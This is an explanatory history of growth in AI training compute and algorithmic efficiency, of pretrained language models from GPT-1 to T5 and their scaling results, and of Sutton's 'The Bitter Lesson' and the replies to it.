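The trend ended around the time OpenAI described it. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added recent large experiments to the chart and found that compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend line would have required roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

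Companies chose to slow down although they had not reached Carey's spending limits and could have afforded to continue. Lyzhov put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 million to $12 million, which is close to Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero and far below $20 billion.

AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual endpoint for a trend line. It took about 24 times as much compute as OpenAI's estimate for Google's translation system, and it and its close relative AlphaZero were two of the last points in a sample of 15. Growth was still fast without them. Compute doubled about every 4.1 months between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search, which Google researchers published in November 2016. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) assembled data on 123 systems and, using 31 of them from OpenAI's period, found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a range of 2.8 to 6.2.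 OpenAI had described those years correctly, but the compute DeepMind used for Go had raised the record so far that other developers needed years to catch up.

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting with the first AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only about every ten months. The ten-month figure is uncertain because they chose the models in this group partly by intuition and included at most 19.

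The compute used to train language models grew rapidly while the overall record for training compute barely moved. GPT-3 took roughly 30,000 times as much compute as the first transformer had three years earlier. That comparison exaggerates the growth in language systems as a whole, since Google's translation system had been much larger than the first transformer.

Brockman's forecast was far too high. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months for five more years, starting from AlphaGo Zero's level, it would have reached about 3 × 10^28 operations for a single run in mid-2023. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis of the chips available for training, puts GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, less than a thousandth of that.

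Growth has since been fast, though well below the 2018 rate. The forum analysis estimates the raw power of the largest training systems from 2022 to 2026. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), covers notable models. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, counts the total stock of chips in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. His colleague Josh You counts quarterly chip sales in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

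| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs (OpenAI) | 2012 to 2017 | 11 to 12 times | 3.4 months |
| Very large models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2015 to 2022 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Largest training systems (*Slowdown After 2028*) | 2022 to 2026 | 3.55 times | 6.6 months |
| Notable models (Stanford, reported by Space War) | Recent years | 5.3 times | 5 months |
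| Total stock of AI chips (Emberson) | Since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| AI chips sold each quarter (Josh You) | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |

Only some of these rows measure training runs. A developer can also use its chips for experiments or for serving customers, so the compute used in single runs need not grow as fast as its stock of chips. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that quarterly rate, Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018, would spend about twice as much in a year as Carey thought Amazon or Google could spend on one experiment, but that total would cover more than a single run.

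### Getting more from each operation

Carey and Garfinkel both paid little attention to the possibility that developers would learn to get the same results from less compute. Hernandez and Brown measured this improvement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained image networks from different years, stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations it had used. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the images and used half as much arithmetic per pass. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, faster than hardware had improved under Moore's law.

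The exact figure depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate fell during training, which often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. Progress was faster in translation, where the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

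They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute". This is how much more compute a developer with 2012 methods would have needed to match the largest systems of 2018. They called the estimate speculative and thought it was probably too low, because it leaves out the improvements that first made new abilities possible. For example, enlarging DeepMind's earlier Atari-playing program until it mastered Go might have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo.

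By these figures, growth in compute contributed far more than better algorithms between 2012 and 2018, at more than tenfold a year compared with about 1.7-fold. More recent estimates suggest that better algorithms now contribute more.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to give each model a single capability number, C. They then assumed that

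C = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same training methods. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

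The uncertainty is large. Two of the Llama families gave yearly factors of four and five, but the third gave 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements save little compute in small runs, or even do harm, but save much more in large ones. If so, some of the gains credited to algorithms would have been impossible without growth in compute.

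Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models was rising by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms alone would account for about 0.3 of that, a little more than half, though the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5.

Jared Kaplan was the first-named author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, this total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the very largest models may have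 used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

In OpenAI's old unit, 10^26 operations is about 1.2 million petaflop/s-days, roughly 600 times AlphaGo Zero's total. Nine years of growth at the 2018 rate would have multiplied AlphaGo Zero's total by more than a billion. Since 10^26 operations is a sixth of Carey's median estimate for 18 years of a human brain, recent models have led the field without reaching the milestone he thought might be relevant to AGI.

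Garfinkel was therefore right that compute could not keep growing at the 2018 rate, but wrong that progress would soon slow as a result. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of leading models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Growth in training compute had slowed by then, but better algorithms, including methods for training models to reason at length, more than made up for the slowdown.

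Amodei and Hernandez said they tracked compute because it measures how powerful a model is. Anthropic now has doubts about using it that way. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says compute tracks progress at the frontier less accurately than outsiders expect, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT之家. A law that covers only models above 10^26 operations could miss some highly capable ones. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers, and McCandlish wants regulators to consider models' capabilities as well.

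## Pretrained language models from GPT-1 to T5, June 2018 to October 2019

Baidu's curves did not show whether a language model with a lower loss could do anything new. Researchers at OpenAI, Google, Facebook and Nvidia soon produced evidence by training larger and larger networks to predict text and testing whether the networks could answer questions, translate or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

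### The sentiment neuron, April 2017

The forerunner of these models was a recurrent network that learned only to predict the next character of a product review. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained it at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon reviews and described it in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next character, and training raises the probability of the one that follows. Next-word prediction works the same way with words or pieces of words. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. One pass through the reviews took a month on four GPUs.

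The researchers then ran sentences through the network and trained a simple classifier on the values of its 4,096 internal units. The classifier reached 91.8% accuracy on a standard test of whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, beating the previous record of 90.2%, set by a combination of 30 models. It needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat every earlier result.

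The researchers could classify 92.3% of longer film reviews correctly as positive or negative using only one of the network's 4,096 units, compared with 92.9% using all of them. When they held that unit at a positive value, the network wrote favourable reviews. Nobody had trained the network to recognize sentiment, but knowing whether a reviewer is pleased makes the next words easier to predict.

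The paper also describes a "capacity ceiling" on Yelp reviews of businesses, where accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Final accuracy was 95.2%, slightly below that of a simple classifier based on common word sequences. The researchers attributed this partly to the training text, which consisted of product reviews and so seldom discussed things like a restaurant's location or atmosphere. The network also seemed to retain mainly the last few sentences of a long review. These problems suggested trying more varied text and a network with a better memory for long passages.

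### Why the transformer suited large numbers of chips

Each step of a recurrent network needs the result of the previous one, so the steps must run in order. OpenAI's review network processed sequences of 256 characters, so every update required 256 consecutive steps. Adding chips let it process more sequences at once but could not reduce the number of consecutive steps.

The transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An operation called attention then replaces the numbers representing each token with a weighted average of the numbers for other tokens. The network calculates the weights itself, so a pronoun's numbers can depend heavily on a name that appeared 300 words earlier. The whole passage is known during training, so a chip can process all its positions at once within each layer instead of one after another. A mask keeps later words out of the calculation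 so that the network cannot copy the word it is supposed to predict.

A 12-layer transformer processes a 512-token passage in 12 successive layers, instead of the 512 successive steps a recurrent network would need. Most of the computation is large matrix multiplications, which GPUs and Google's TPUs do quickly and which engineers can divide among many chips. The advantage is smaller when generating text, because the transformer still produces one token at a time. The computation needed for attention also grows with the square of the passage's length.

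### GPT-1

OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning*, published on June 11, 2018, introduced the model now known as GPT-1, a 12-layer transformer with 117 million parameters. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained it to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, making 100 passes through them (*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*). They chose books because a model can learn to use distant context from long stretches of continuous text.

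OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-1 separately for each task, adding one small output layer and continuing to train all the parameters on labelled examples, usually for only three passes through the data. For a multiple-choice question, the document, the question and each possible answer were joined into a single text, and the network scored each version. Earlier systems often used a network designed for each task, but GPT-1 used nearly the same network throughout and set records on 9 of 12 datasets. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, it scored 86.5%, against a previous best of 77.6%.

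Two control experiments tested the effects of pretraining and network design separately. Removing pretraining lowered the average score across eight tasks from 74.7 to 59.9. Keeping pretraining but replacing the transformer with a recurrent LSTM lowered it to 69.1. The LSTM had only one layer, so the two networks differed in size as well as design.

The researchers also tested the model zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, for example, they added "very" to the end of it and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Scores on several such tests rose steadily during pretraining, as the model got better at predicting text from books.

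### BERT

A model that processes text from left to right cannot use later words to predict a missing one. In "she poured the ___ into her coffee", the best clue is "coffee", which comes after the gap. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) therefore trained BERT, a transformer, to fill gaps using the words on both sides. They selected 15% of the tokens at random for BERT to predict and replaced most of these with a blank marker. Because blanks never appear during fine-tuning, they replaced a tenth of the selected tokens with random ones and left another tenth unchanged. They also trained BERT to predict whether one passage followed another in the original document.

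BERT had two versions, one with 110 million parameters, to match GPT-1's size, and one with 340 million. Both learned from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, about four times as much text as GPT-1. The larger version trained for four days on 64 TPU chips. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, compared with GPT-1's 72.8. Starting from the pretrained network, other researchers could reproduce the paper's results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

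The group isolated the effect of the training objective by training the smaller network on the same text from left to right. This version scored 77.8 on SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the gap-filling version scored 87.9. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the left-to-right version scored 82.1%, about the same as GPT-1, even though GPT-1 had trained on only a quarter as much text.

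Devlin and colleagues also trained six networks of different sizes on the same text. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 77.9% with the smallest network, which had three layers, to 86.6% with the largest, which had 24. It rose almost as much, from 79.8% to 87.8%, on a test with only 3,600 labelled training examples. They believed they were the first to show convincingly that very large models help even on tasks with very few training examples, provided the models have had enough pretraining.

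### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, as a "direct scale-up of GPT" with more than ten times the parameters and data. OpenAI initially withheld the largest version for fear of misuse.

GPT-2 was trained on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, Reddit's measure of user approval. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted varied text because ordinary web pages contain accidental demonstrations of many tasks. For example, an article may quote a French sentence and then translate it, and a model that has learned to translate will predict the translation better.

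"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" trained GPT-2 in four sizes and tested all of them zero-shot. The table gives some of the results, measured by accuracy (higher is better) or perplexity (lower is better). Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, which equals the number of equally likely words that would leave the model just as uncertain.

| Test | Previous best | 117 million | 345 million | 762 million | 1.5 billion |
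|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA), accuracy | 59.2% | 46.0% | 55.5% | 60.1% | 63.2% |
| Missing nouns in children's books, accuracy | 85.7% | 87.7% | 92.4% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| Missing names in children's books, accuracy | 82.3% | 83.4% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103), perplexity | 18.3 | 37.5 | 26.4 | 22.1 | 17.5 |
| News text (Penn Treebank), perplexity | 46.5 | 65.9 | 47.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 |
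| Shuffled news sentences (One Billion Word), perplexity | 21.8 | 75.2 | 55.7 | 44.6 | 42.2 |

Almost every increase in model size improved results. The largest model set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was a dataset of shuffled sentences, which offers no useful context beyond each sentence.

All four models still underfitted WebText, meaning that they had not learned all they could from it. Their loss on pages held out from training was close to their loss on the training pages, and both fell as the models grew. If the largest model had been memorizing WebText, its training loss would have been well below its held-out loss. Longer training was also still reducing the loss. OpenAI could therefore expect further gains from a larger model or longer training on the same text, although underfitting alone does not indicate how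 large the gains would be.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, cites Baidu's 2017 study and reports that similar trends seemed to hold for individual tasks and in models with more than a billion parameters, though with much more noise. GPT-2's developers therefore knew of Baidu's curves by the time they published, but the citation doesn't show whether the curves influenced the decision to build the model.

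### Two readings of GPT-2's bad translations

GPT-2 did badly on tasks further from plain text prediction. It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, while systems that could search documents answered 30% to 50%. Its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random. Its English-to-French translations were slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual dictionary. Radford and colleagues called this zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice.

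Some of the same results were promising. The smallest model answered at most 1% of the factual questions correctly, so size clearly mattered. On a test of conversations about a document, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, which matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. People scored 89. GPT-2 translated considerably better from French to English than from English to French. Its translation performance surprised the researchers, who had tried to remove foreign-language pages and later found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training data.

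Amodei, a co-author, explained in a 2023 a16z interview why GPT-2 had convinced him that scaling would keep working. He recalled giving the model five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth in English, which it translated terribly. He and his colleagues were struck that the model had picked up the pattern at all, though some people concluded that OpenAI had made "a bot that translates really badly". Amodei and his colleagues thought predicting the next word was such a rich objective that they saw no reason why models would stop improving as they grew.

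OpenAI had published a cautious version of this argument in 2019. It treated the tasks as part of general language modelling, so it expected scores to improve with more compute and data. Amodei's stronger version comes from an interview four years later, after the prediction had proved correct. Both readings fitted the evidence of February 2019, because scores were poor but rose with model size, and four models were too few to estimate how much larger a model would have to be to translate usefully.

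### RoBERTa and the effect of better training

In *RoBERTa* (July 2019), Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook and the University of Washington showed how much a model could improve without getting larger. They used the design of the larger BERT with a bigger vocabulary, for a total of 355 million parameters. They dropped the task of judging whether passages were consecutive, used long sequences throughout, and hid different words each time a passage appeared. Each update used about 8,000 sequences instead of 256. The first run used BERT's training text and took about a day on 1,024 GPUs. They then added more text, and after that trained for longer.

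| Training run | Text | Sequences processed | Score on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 16 GB | 0.26 billion | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, on BERT's text | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.3 |
| With more text | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.7 |
| Trained for longer | 160 GB | 2.5 billion | 88.7 |
| Trained for longer still | 160 GB | 4.1 billion | 89.4 |

SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the accompanying paragraph doesn't answer, and the system must recognize them. The score rose by 7.6 points in total, 5.5 of them before the researchers added any training text.

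The 5.5-point gain should not be credited entirely to better settings, since much of it may have come from additional training compute. The first RoBERTa run processed about three times as many sequences as BERT. BERT's developers had also used sequences of only 128 tokens for 90% of their updates, so if their batches stayed at 256 sequences, RoBERTa processed nearly ten times as many tokens.

Training on ten times as much text probably could have helped by more than the 0.4 points measured, because the number of updates stayed the same and the network made only about a tenth as many passes through the larger collection. The further 1.7 points from longer training may have depended on the extra text. Kolesnikov's group at Google found the same interaction in image recognition, where a larger dataset helped only if training lasted long enough. The new text was also more varied, and Liu and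 colleagues did not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

BERT had been undertrained, which cast doubt on other groups' claims to have found better training objectives. One of those groups' models, XLNet, had used nearly ten times as much text as BERT and processed four times as many sequences. RoBERTa kept BERT's original gap-filling objective and matched or beat XLNet on most tests. The RoBERTa paper asked whether "mundane details like dataset size and training time" mattered more than new designs and objectives. The longest-trained RoBERTa model still showed no sign of overfitting.

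### Megatron-LM

By then, GPU memory was limiting model size. At four bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 32 gigabytes, all the memory on one of Nvidia's best GPUs at the time, and training needs several more numbers per parameter. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) showed how to split each layer of a transformer across several GPUs by adding a few lines to existing software.

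Part of each layer multiplies its input X by a table of parameters A, applies a non-linear function called GeLU, and multiplies the result by a second table B. Suppose there are two GPUs. Nvidia's researchers gave each one half of the columns of A. The first GPU then calculates GeLU(XA₁) and the second GeLU(XA₂), and neither needs the other's numbers. Had they divided A by rows, each GPU would have had only part of every sum. The GPUs would then have had to exchange results before applying GeLU, because GeLU(u + v) is not GeLU(u) + GeLU(v). They divided B by rows to match, so that one addition at the end gives the full result:

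output = GeLU(XA₁)B₁ + GeLU(XA₂)B₂.

The attention part of a layer is easier to divide because it already consists of separate calculations, called heads, and each GPU can compute some of them. Each layer needs only two exchanges between GPUs to compute the model's output and two more to compute how to adjust the parameters.

Nvidia's largest model had 8.3 billion parameters, split across eight GPUs. Nvidia ran 64 copies on different batches of text, using 512 GPUs. Each GPU ran at about three-quarters of the speed that a smaller model reached on a single GPU. At the published speed, the full run of 300,000 updates would take about nine days. Its total compute, estimated by counting operations, was roughly 90 petaflop/s-days, about a twentieth of what DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero.

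Nvidia trained language models with 355 million, 2.5 billion and 8.3 billion parameters on the same 174 gigabytes of text for the same number of updates. As model size increased, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 19.3 to 12.8 to 10.8, and accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 45.2% to 61.7% to 66.5%.

Enlarging BERT was harder. Another group had found that a version with 1.3 billion parameters did worse than the original with about 340 million, which could easily have been mistaken for a limit on useful size. In a 2020 revision of their paper, Shoeybi and colleagues traced the problem to where each layer applied layer normalization, a step that keeps the numbers in a steady range. After they moved this step, the 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the smaller one, and a model with 3.9 billion parameters did even better.

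### T5

The largest model of this period, T5, came from Google in October 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) treated every task as producing text from text. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model learned to output "Das ist gut." For classification tasks, it wrote out the label as a word. Using one format let the researchers compare objectives, network designs and datasets with the same training procedure. Sharan Narang, one of the researchers, had also co-written Baidu's 2017 paper.

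Google's researchers trained T5 on a month of web pages, after removing most of the rubbish with simple rules. For example, they kept only lines that ended in punctuation, and to exclude programming code they dropped any page containing a curly bracket. This left about 750 gigabytes of English, almost 20 times as much as WebText. They trained models with up to 11 billion parameters on sections of Google's TPU pods, supercomputers with 1,024 chips each, and set records in summarization, question answering and text classification.

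"Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer", which introduced T5, compared ways of using four times as much compute. Starting from a standard model, the options were to train it for four times as long, use batches four times as large, double both its size and its training time, make it four times as large with no extra training steps, or combine the predictions of four separately trained models.

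Every way of using the extra compute helped, but enlarging the model generally helped more than only training for longer or using larger batches. Quadrupling the model's size gave about the same results as doubling both size and training time. The experiment came closer than any other in this series to testing how best to divide compute between a larger model and more training, a question researchers later answered with scaling laws. But it covered only a single fourfold increase in compute, so it could not show whether the best division changes at larger scales. A larger model also takes more compute each time someone uses it, which matters when choosing between options with similar scores.

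### From 117 million to 11 billion parameters

| Model | Date | Parameters | Growth since GPT-1 | Doubling time since GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | | |
| BERT | October 2018 | 340 million | 2.9 times | 2.6 months |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 13 times | 2.2 months |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 355 million | 3 times | Not a record |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 71 times | 2.4 months |
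| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | 94 times | 2.4 months |

The 94-fold increase in parameters from GPT-1 to T5 is about 6.6 doublings in 16 months, or one every 2.4 months. Devlin and colleagues mention a transformer from August 2018 that was larger than GPT-1, with 235 million parameters. Starting from that model instead gives a doubling time of 2.5 months.

Compute grew even faster than model size, because the larger models also processed more text. Counting operations gives about 0.27 petaflop/s-days for GPT-1, and Megatron-LM used roughly 340 times as much 15 months later. Developers could keep up this pace only because they had started so far below the largest runs in other fields. Like OpenAI's chart of training compute, the table measures only an input to training and not the performance that resulted.

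### Doubts about the tests and the cost

Models could score well on reading tests without understanding what they read. On SQuAD, a combination of BERT models scored 93.2, above the human score of 91.2. But Jia and Liang had shown in 2017 that earlier systems with good SQuAD scores failed when a misleading sentence was added to the paragraph. GPT-2's developers noticed that it often relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

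Parts of the benchmarks were also faulty. On one of GLUE's nine tests, every trained system had done worse than always giving the more common answer, so BERT's submission gave that answer every time. RoBERTa scored 89% on the test, but with a reformatted version of the data and a special training method.

Scores also rose on harder tests, which is one reply to such doubts. RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, includes many that require reasoning. GPT-1 answered 59% correctly, BERT 72%, RoBERTa 83% and Nvidia's largest BERT-style model 89.5%. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come from quirks of a single dataset, though a larger model may also be better at finding shortcuts.

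A related concern was that training data from the web might contain the test material. GPT-2's developers searched WebText for eight-word sequences from the tests. WebText contained 3.2% of the sequences in common test sets, while the tests' own training sets contained 5.9%. When the developers removed every overlapping example from LAMBADA, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

Pretraining took a lot of computation and electricity. The GPUs in RoBERTa's first run drew up to 300 watts each, so 1,024 of them would use up to about 7,400 kilowatt-hours in a day, roughly what an average American home uses in eight months. The longest run had five times as many updates. A model needs pretraining only once, and Google and Facebook released theirs, which others could fine-tune in hours at most. This helped people who wanted to use the models but not those who wanted to study how training choices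 affected them. Liu and colleagues, who developed RoBERTa, wrote that the computation required limited how thoroughly anyone could tune a model, and that private datasets made it hard to tell which changes had helped.

### Why the sequence was not a scaling law

These models' scores tended to rise with their size, but size was not the only difference between them. GPT-1 and GPT-2 predicted the next token, while BERT and RoBERTa predicted masked tokens. The models also trained on different text for different lengths of time, and developers fine-tuned only some of them before testing.

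It is easier to tell what each change contributed from experiments that changed fewer things at once. The table uses accuracy on MNLI, and its last column shows the share of the remaining errors that each change removed.

| Change | Source | Accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps instead of predicting the next token | Devlin and colleagues | 82.1% to 83.9% | 10% |
| 3 times as many parameters | Devlin and colleagues | 84.4% to 86.6% | 14% |
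| Better and longer training on similar text | Liu and colleagues | 86.6% to 89.0% | 18% |
| 10 times as much text, same number of updates | Liu and colleagues | 89.0% to 89.3% | 3% |
| 5 times as many updates | Liu and colleagues | 89.3% to 90.2% | 8% |
| 12 times as many parameters | Shoeybi and colleagues | 89.7% to 91.4% | 17% |

Retraining BERT at the same size removed about as many errors as making a well-trained model 12 times as large. Increasing size did reduce errors, but someone comparing BERT with a later, larger model would have attributed to size some gains that came from changes in training.

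The results closest to a scaling law come from comparing models within a single family. On WikiText-103, the losses of the four GPT-2 models, calculated as the logarithms of their perplexities, fall roughly as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.09. For Nvidia's three models, the exponent is about −0.07. Halving the loss would take about 2,000 times as many parameters at the GPT-2 rate and more than 20,000 times as many at the Nvidia rate. Three or four models per family are too few to determine which exponent is more accurate, or whether a power law is the right formula.

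Estimating the exponent from both families together exaggerates the benefit of size. A line from OpenAI's 345-million-parameter model to Nvidia's largest gives an exponent of −0.10, but the two companies' models performed differently even at nearly the same size. OpenAI's 345-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 26.4 on this test, and Nvidia's 355-million-parameter model had 19.3. Part of the reason is probably that OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from its training text, while Nvidia had removed only the articles used in the test.

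On LAMBADA, by contrast, OpenAI's model scored higher, at 55.5% to 45.2% for Nvidia's. Differences in scoring rules can easily produce a gap this large. OpenAI had raised its largest model's accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2% by ruling out certain common words as answers.

Even within a family, the larger models used more compute, because every size trained for the same number of updates. The comparisons therefore could not show whether a smaller model trained for longer would have done as well with the same compute. To find out, researchers would have had to train one design at many sizes, with varying amounts of text and training time, and fit a formula to the results.

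## Sutton's essay The Bitter Lesson and the replies to it, March 2019 onwards

Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* on March 13, 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and DeepMind, was a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. His main conclusion from 70 years of AI research was that general methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin" (Sutton, 2019).

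### The argument of the essay

Sutton begins by noting that the price of computing has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers usually plan a project as if the available computing power were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge of the task would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge.

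In principle, researchers could combine built-in knowledge with more computation. Sutton thinks they seldom do, because the two compete for their time and people become attached to their approach. He also argues that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. He supports his argument with four cases.

| Field | Knowledge that researchers built in | What overtook it |
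|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Massive search through possible moves, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Go | Special features of the game, used to avoid search | Search at scale, combined with learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract | Statistical models in the 1970s, and later deep learning |
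| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Convolutional neural networks |

Sutton sees the same four steps in each case. Researchers build knowledge into a program, which satisfies them and helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and the added knowledge may even hold it back. Finally, a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses much more computation for search and learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers preferred the losing approach, which they had modelled on how they believed their own minds worked.

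Sutton advises developers to stop building simple accounts of space, objects or symmetries into their systems, because the world is endlessly complex. He says they should build in only "meta-methods", which let a system discover such things for itself.

Sutton said in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the essay came from long experience, including the era of symbolic AI. He said he had given a talk on the idea at least a year earlier, so the essay was not a response to GPT-2. It mentions neither GPT-2 nor Baidu's power laws, and it contains no fitted curve. On language, Sutton wrote only that statistics and computation had gradually come to dominate the field. He did not discuss safety or take a position on security or fairness, although TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) accuses the essay of advocating less concern for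 all three.

### Sutton's pattern as a pair of curves

Sutton's four steps describe two learning systems whose error curves cross as computation grows. Suppose a program with a lot of built-in knowledge has an error rate of 20% and a compute exponent of −0.05, while a more general program starts at 40% with an exponent of −0.20. With 100 times the compute, both have an error rate of about 16%. With 10,000 times the compute, the general program's error rate falls to 6.3% and the other's to 12.6%.

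If the two exponents were equal, the curves would never cross. The program with built-in knowledge would keep its lead at every scale, and the best policy would be to give it more compute. Baidu measured nearly parallel curves in 2017 when it compared network designs. All of the designs were neural networks that learned from data, so the result does not contradict Sutton's account of hand-written rules, but it does suggest that a human idea can lower the error without causing a plateau later.

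The argument also depends on how quickly extra compute can replace a good idea. Suppose an idea cuts the error by 10%. The table shows how much extra compute would achieve the same reduction, using the exponents that Baidu's measurements imply (−0.20 for ImageNet and −0.039 for predicting words) and ignoring any irreducible error.

| Task | Extra compute needed | Time if compute doubles every two years | Time if it doubles every 3.4 months |
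|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.7 times | 18 months | 2.6 months |
| Predicting words | 15 times | 7.8 years | 13 months |

For ImageNet, Sutton's claim that the necessary compute becomes available soon after a typical project ends is reasonable even at the slower pace, roughly that of Moore's law. For language models, the claim holds only if developers also spend much more on each training run. Seeing this difference requires exponents, which Sutton's historical pattern lacked.

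### Knowledge in architectures and datasets

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton six days later in *A Better Lesson*. He thought that learning systems still relied on human ingenuity, which their developers had merely moved into the design of networks and datasets. He called this move "sleight of hand".

Brooks's main example was convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a filter that detects an eye in one corner detects it everywhere. People built this in because they knew objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for training by "many orders of magnitude". Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement learning researcher at Oxford, also cited convolution. He argued that the question was which knowledge to build in,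 not whether to build in any.

Sutton had counted the same networks as a success for general methods, since they used "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Both descriptions are fair, because a convolutional network contains less human knowledge than the vision programs it replaced but more than a network with no assumptions about images.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch like a word in a sentence, later provided a test. Attention can connect any two patches, so the network has to learn most of what convolution builds in. According to *the bitter lesson six years on*, vision transformers beat convolutional networks once researchers trained them on more than 300 million images. Zhai and colleagues' larger versions then overtook the convolutional network from *Big Transfer* on ImageNet.

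Convolution fits Sutton's pattern well. It was valuable when researchers had a million images and became unnecessary when they had several hundred million. Brooks was still right that it saves a network a lot of learning, since 300 million images is more than 200 times the standard ImageNet training set.

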